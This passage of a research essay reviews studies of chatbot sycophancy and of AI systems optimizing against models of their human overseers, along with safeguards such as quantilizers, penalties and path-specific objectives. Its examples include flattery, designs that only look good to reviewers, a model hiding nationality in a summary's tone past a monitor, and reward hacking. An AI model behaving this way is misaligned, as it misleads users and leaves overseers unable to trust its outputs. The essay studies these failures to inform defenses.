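They compare this user to the judge, and the comparison also shows why her risk is small. If sycophancy among bots really is distributed as she assumes, her confidence is calibrated, so when she is 99% sure, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Her average chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is therefore at most 1 in 99, though the chance can be higher for bots at a particular level of sycophancy. The naive user has no such protection because she is wrong about where the replies come from. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase could affect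 many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

These simulations used ideal reasoners rather than real people. Chandra and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how well people could resist such a chatbot. But the simulated user has no other source of information and never leaves the conversation. A person who reasons much less well could still do better by asking a doctor or a friend.

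### How real chatbots and real people compare

In a direct follow-up, *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) kept the simulated user but replaced the bot with a real one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they instructed to be highly sycophantic. The user spiraled in all 200 conversations when they counted ambiguous replies as agreement, and in 56% when they counted them as disagreement. Without the instruction, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals. They conclude that the danger lies mainly in how companies configure a chatbot, for example to validate the users of a companion app.

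An experiment suggests that default behavior can still be a problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and said how sure they were, and between rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set. The rule was that all the numbers are even. If someone guesses "each number goes up by 2" and then sees 8-10-12, the new set fits the real rule but doesn't help her discover that her guess is too narrow.

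| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict it | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which makes the confidence figures less certain.

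Their mathematical analysis explains how confidence can rise without progress. Suppose a Bayesian user states a guess drawn from her own beliefs, and the chatbot gives an example drawn from that guess. Averaged over all the guesses she might have stated, the examples are distributed exactly as she already expected, so her average belief doesn't change. But a user who keeps seeing examples drawn from one guess becomes steadily surer of it.

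The two results for default chatbots are consistent if GPT-4o tends not to endorse dubious claims, while GPT-5.1 still tends to select examples that suit the user. GPT-5.1 would then resemble the truthful sycophant. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and the number game took about five minutes, with nothing at stake for participants.

The main evidence against reading the simulations as a forecast is a larger experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI advice was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering disproportionately many considerations in favor of their existing leanings. Yet on average it moved their choices away from those leanings, which the vast majority of the experts surveyed had not expected. Making the AI more sycophantic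 weakened this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighs the flattery.

An average like this doesn't rule out rare disasters. In the simulations too, most users who talk to a mildly sycophantic bot learn the truth, and only a minority spiral. Chat logs from people who had delusions give some idea of these exceptions. In the logs analyzed in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which chatbot and user influence each other fit the conversations significantly better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user (p < 0.001), which is consistent with the feedback loop in the simulations. The logs can't show how common such loops are, because everyone in the sample had delusions, and the better fit alone doesn't prove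 that the chatbots caused the delusions.

### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

An overseer who reviews an AI system's work is in a position like the judge's. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a highly capable AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with persuasive arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether this should reassure the developers depends on whether the system has a model of the people judging it.

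Suppose 10% of the designs the system could propose are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 67% of approved designs are good.

Suppose the system now searches for designs that its human model predicts the reviewers will like. If the model is poor, the search may find mostly designs that only the model rates highly. The reviewers reject these, so their approval is still useful evidence that a design is good. If the model is accurate, the search finds bad designs that look good to the reviewers. If they now approve 60% of the bad designs, they pass 90 good ones and 540 bad ones, so only 14% of approved designs are good. Approval then gives them almost no information, since they already knew that 10% of all the designs were good.

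Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. A student's score is a fair measure of what she knows if she has studied the subject. If she has studied only past exams, the score measures her ability to pass exams, and a higher score may reveal less about her knowledge of the subject. They describe the reviewers as an audit, which is more useful the less the system knows about how the audit works.

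The calculation understates the benefit of human models by holding the share of good designs at 10%. A system that understands what people want from a transit network should also propose more good designs. But 57% of its designs would have to be good to bring the probability that an approved design is good back to 67%. Whether the system reaches that share depends on whether good designs are harder to produce than designs that merely look good, and Kumar and Garrabrant say their worry depends on this too.

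The problem can also arise in a system without a human model. If reviewers spot a flawed design, the developers will adjust the system and try again, and many rounds of this may produce a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be much weaker, because it acts only when people review a design, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval throughout its search. They don't present their argument as decisive. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and a transit network in particular exists to serve them.

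### Whether oversight can make up for it

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated these points with Garrabrant in a conversation published in 2021. His main objection is that avoiding human models means giving up a valuable form of oversight. People can judge a system by its results alone, or they can also examine how it reached them and correct its reasoning. Correcting the reasoning could make the system much safer, but the system will also learn about people from their corrections.

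Shah thinks that how much a system needs to know about people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A physics system needs to know little about people even if they train it, while a marketing system has to model them in any case. He accepted that feedback on reasoning gives a physics system a good deal of information about people. He also argued that ignorance of people is a temporary protection, because a far more capable physics system with goals of its own would have reasons to learn about them, and nobody would have trained it to care what they want.

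Garrabrant replied that it may be feasible to check whether a system is thinking about people at all. But once it has a legitimate reason to think about them, he saw little hope of telling whether it is trying to help or manipulate them. Both he and Shah thought that an approach without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because he was not satisfied with any alternative, while Shah preferred to improve oversight.

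In the transit example, their disagreement depends on how many bad designs a second group of reviewers would catch. Suppose this group examines the reasoning behind the 630 approved designs, accepts all the good ones and catches 90% of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good designs and 54 bad ones, so 62.5% of the accepted designs are good, nearly the same share as before the system had a human model. If the system has also learned what convinces the second group, and they catch only 20% of the bad designs, the share is 17%. Shah's optimism about oversight amounts to expecting something like the first case, and Garrabrant fears the second.

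## Safeguards, and which failure each one addresses

Most of the proposed safeguards work better against artifacts of the model than against the overseer's real blind spots. They rely at some point on the overseer's verdict, which those blind spots also affect. Limiting the search is an exception, because it doesn't require anyone to know whether an error lies in the model or in the person.

### Searching less hard

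Jessica Taylor's proposed quantilizer starts from a distribution P of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring share q of them instead of taking the highest-scoring action. In the formal version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each action x above the cutoff has probability P(x)/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under P. If ordinary behavior leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

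*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. In the earlier example of an overseer who would overrate one of 1,000 candidates by 20 points, a full search through an accurate model of her averaged 0 points of real value. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten, so it selects the bad candidate 10% of the time and averages a little over 2 points of real value. It does equally well if the 20-point error is the model's instead of hers.

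Without any such candidate, the full search would get 2.9 points and the quantilizer about 2.4, so caution lowers the score by about half a point. The protection also disappears if the flaw is common, because ten bad candidates would fill the top ten. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions would come from. This is a serious problem for some blind spots. People flatter each other all the time, so a chatbot that stays close to ordinary conversation can still flatter.

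Designers can also let the system optimize but penalize it for departing from ordinary behavior. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove how much protection this gives. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward under some base policy. Then any new policy satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. It is 0 if the two mixes are the same, and 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer.

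Even with a good model, the guarantee covers only fairly mild optimization. If r = 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve, choosing from the top fifth raises the score by 1.4 standard deviations, and χ² is 4, so the true reward must rise by at least (1.4 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the score by 1.75, but χ² is then 9 and the subtracted term grows from 1.2 to 1.8. The true reward may well still rise, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall.

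The penalty did better in simulations than this suggests. In one simulation, self-driving cars that optimized average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The table gives the true reward in four of the tests (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | Score alone | Score with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
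|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

The penalty prevented the collapse every time. It kept about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are somewhat high because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. The chatbot test used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one to supply the score, so it could reveal artifacts of the small model but not mistakes that people make. None of the tasks used an explicit cognitive model of an overseer.

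*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making agents optimize less strongly is not a practical safeguard, because it restricts all of their planning, good and bad, and so reduces performance too much.

### Scoring with several models and keeping the lowest score

A system can also score each candidate with several models of the human and use the lowest score. Suppose people's responses have a standard deviation of 1 and each model's errors have a standard deviation of 2. With a single model, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates gets an average response of 1.4. With three models whose errors are independent, it gets about 2.1, whether the system uses the lowest score or the average.

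The two rules differ when one model has a serious bug. If that model overrates a candidate by 20 points, the average of the three scores rises by almost 7, and the candidate usually wins. The lowest score hardly changes, because the other two models don't have the bug. The meaningless images in which two classifiers confidently detected different digits suggest that such cases are common. A rule requiring both classifiers to detect the same digit would have rejected those images, although Golan and colleagues did not test such a rule as a safeguard.

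When each candidate is judged by its lowest score across several models of the overseer, a good candidate loses if any one model scores it too low, and adding models makes this more likely. The method also fails when the models share an error, because they will all score the same flawed artifact too highly. Accurate models all reproduce the overseer's mistakes, so using the lowest score helps with those mistakes only if the set includes a model of someone who would not make them. For the images that misled people who saw them for about 70 milliseconds, this could be a model of the same viewer with unlimited time.

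### Testing on people and refitting the model

The most direct remedy for artifacts is to show optimized inputs to people, record their responses, and refit the model to those responses as well. Wei and colleagues did this with their ambiguous digits, which greatly improved their predictions of people's answers but only modestly improved their control over those answers. Their model was a neural network. The designers of the kitchen animations did use an explicit cognitive model, but they repaired it by thinking about audiences instead of refitting it to audiences' answers.

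One round of repairs may not be enough. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulator won by running away across an endless plain. The researchers walled in the area and penalized leaving it. The hiders then learned to push ramps out through the walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Sometimes one fix is enough. An agent meant to explore a Pokémon game earned its novelty reward by watching animated flowers and water, until its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new. Dharna and colleagues advise developers not to trust a new objective even after extensive testing.

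Refitting the model can lead the search to exploit the overseer's blind spots. Suppose the overseer overrates a candidate by 20 points, the model doesn't predict this, and a test happens to include that candidate. If the designers treat her rating as correct, they will add the 20 points to the model, and the next search will select that candidate. They need a record of the candidate's actual worth as well as her rating.

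The simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and the ball shows this. In Lang and Forré's account, people gave the approval themselves, so nobody had to model how people judge depth or check whether the illusion would also fool them.

A search guided by feedback from real people can therefore reach a blind spot that no one has modeled. To catch the mistake, someone had to know where the hand really was, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere. Refitting on the mistaken approvals would only have confirmed that hovering earns approval, but a second camera could have changed people's verdicts.

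### Cutting the path from action to verdict

A different approach leaves the blind spot in place but removes the reward for exploiting it. Consider a system that maintains a building's boiler. A pressure gauge measures the repair, and the building's manager adds her own rating. The system's action affects its score along two paths:

action → condition of the boiler → score

action → what the manager believes → score

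Designers can cut the arrow from the action to her beliefs. They compute the score as if she believed whatever she would have believed under some default action, such as sending no report. The values here are made up:

| Action | Through the boiler | Through her beliefs | Full score | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair, no report | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor repair, flattering report | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
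| Good repair, true warning about the wiring | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

With the full score, the system does a poor job on the repair and flatters her. The cut leads it to do a good job but say nothing. A warning would have been best for her, since it takes a little time but lets her prevent a fire. However, the warning helps her by changing what she believes, and the cut removes such effects from the score, so the system has no reason to give it. The cut also depends on the gauge, because if her verdict were the only measure of the repair, every effect on the score would run through her beliefs and the cut would leave nothing to optimize.

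*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. In its example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short way, which earns a reward of 10, while the long way earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

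They also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted, because showing people articles they like changes their tastes even when the recommender isn't rewarded for changing them. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to mislead its overseer can still mislead her by accident. The method removes the incentive to look for artifacts or blind spots along the path it cuts, but it doesn't make them rarer.

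An explicit cognitive model has an advantage here because it includes a separate variable for what the person believes, so designers can cut the causal path that runs through those beliefs, whereas an ordinary reward model goes directly from output to verdict. The recommender study didn't test this advantage, since it represented users by their chances of clicking on each type of article. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real beliefs are hard to observe.

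One safeguard is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and score outputs with the frozen model. The system then gains nothing by changing what the person wants, but it can still exploit any error in the model.

In a planner that uses gradients, the nearest equivalent is to stop the gradient at the human model. For the driving planner, this means setting du_H*/du_R to zero, which leaves only

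dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R

With the gradient stopped, the car no longer looks for ways to slow the other driver down, but it also can't plan on her making room when it merges, so it returns to the timid driving the planner was meant to overcome. A search that tries many plans and keeps the best could still find ones that slow her down. To prevent that, the designers would have to hold her predicted response fixed when they compute the score.

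Another safeguard is to stop rewarding an action for what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. In one test, a language model summarized a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data was designed so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and a monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, the summary was not rewarded for the later decision, and the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

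MONA protects against plans that influence the overseer or her instruments to get a better evaluation later, but not against a single output that exploits a blind spot. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot fix sycophancy and leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. It also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance, and they don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. In their language-model tests, other language models gave the approval, so the tests didn't involve real overseers or explicit models of them.

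Ideally, a cut would block manipulation and let honest warnings through. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, attempt something similar in the opposite direction, protecting a language model's reports from pressure by a user. They adjust the model's internal activity using its own report in a version of the conversation without the pressure, aiming for answers that ignore the user's insistence but still respond to evidence. In their benchmark, the same disagreement counts as evidence or as pressure depending on how reliable its stated source is. Protecting an overseer would require a similar distinction among the things that change her mind.

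### Judges the system has not modeled

Designers can also keep some judges out of the system's training data and consult them only at the end. Almost any attentive judge will catch an artifact, because it never worked on people. But new judges protect against blind spots only if they don't make the same mistakes as the people who were modeled. Li and Yin's explanations and the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained both influenced people who had supplied no data for the human model.

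The judges therefore need to make different mistakes from the people in the training data. Suppose 70% of people share a blind spot, and any one of five randomly chosen judges can reject an output. All five will miss a flaw in that blind spot about 17% of the time. If everyone shares the blind spot, adding judges doesn't help.

Judges also become less useful each time developers act on their verdicts. Suppose the judges would wrongly approve 5% of bad designs. A team that keeps submitting new bad designs has a 64% chance of getting one approved within 20 attempts, even if nobody intends to fool the judges. To keep the audit independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant want, developers must limit the number of attempts or find new judges, and people with relevant expertise and unusual blind spots are hard to find.

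### Training the overseer to fit the model

Designers can also reduce the mismatch by changing how the person answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins or reaching its goal. One common human model, partial return, predicts people will prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. Another, based on regret, predicts they will prefer the clip in which it makes better decisions. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may do well under the first model and badly under the second.

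The researchers tried to get people to follow one model or the other. The table gives the share of answers that each model predicted correctly, without and with the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant quantity beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then testing in a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
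| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first intervention involved 124 people, but it requires knowing the reward that the system is supposed to learn. The others used only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treated each person's answers, up to 50, as independent, so the results are weaker evidence about people in general than the small p-values suggest. Better agreement with the model also didn't always lead to better learning. After people learned the partial-return rule, the rewards inferred from their answers in the same game were comparatively poor, because the comparisons left too much about the reward undetermined.

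One objection to teaching people a rule for expressing preferences is that it changes the person to suit the machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That defense is reasonable if people accept the rule as a way of saying what they want. On a scale where 7 meant they always agreed with the rule, people who had learned the regret rule averaged 6.3, but those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2. Some people in the partial return group were apparently recording preferences they didn't hold.

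Training overseers can also turn an error in the human model into an error that people actually make. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that people will approve of a vehicle that collects coins and never heads for its goal. An untrained overseer would reject that behavior and expose the error. An overseer who has learned to judge the vehicle by its points so far will approve, making the model's prediction accurate even though the vehicle's behavior has not improved.

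### Doing without a human model

A system with no model of people can't search one for artifacts or blind spots. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such a system would also be less dangerous if it had a bug. If the bug reversed the sign of the system's goal, they would rather the goal concerned abstract puzzles than what people want. They point to existing work that could help build such systems, such as ways to measure side effects, formal specifications and methods of containment.

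They concede that it is unclear how to put such a system to good use. If a system only proves theorems, a program can check its work without a human verdict, but someone still has to turn the theorems into something people need. Most useful tasks are hard to specify without leaving out things people care about, and the usual way to fill those gaps is to have the machine work out what people mean. Modeling people may also be the best way to do many tasks well.

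Even tasks that seem unrelated to people can reveal something about them, since a puzzle contains information about its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Large language models are trained on human text, so leaving out an explicit program for modeling human beliefs would not remove what they have already learned about people. Avoiding human models is therefore a better safeguard for narrow technical systems than for large language models.
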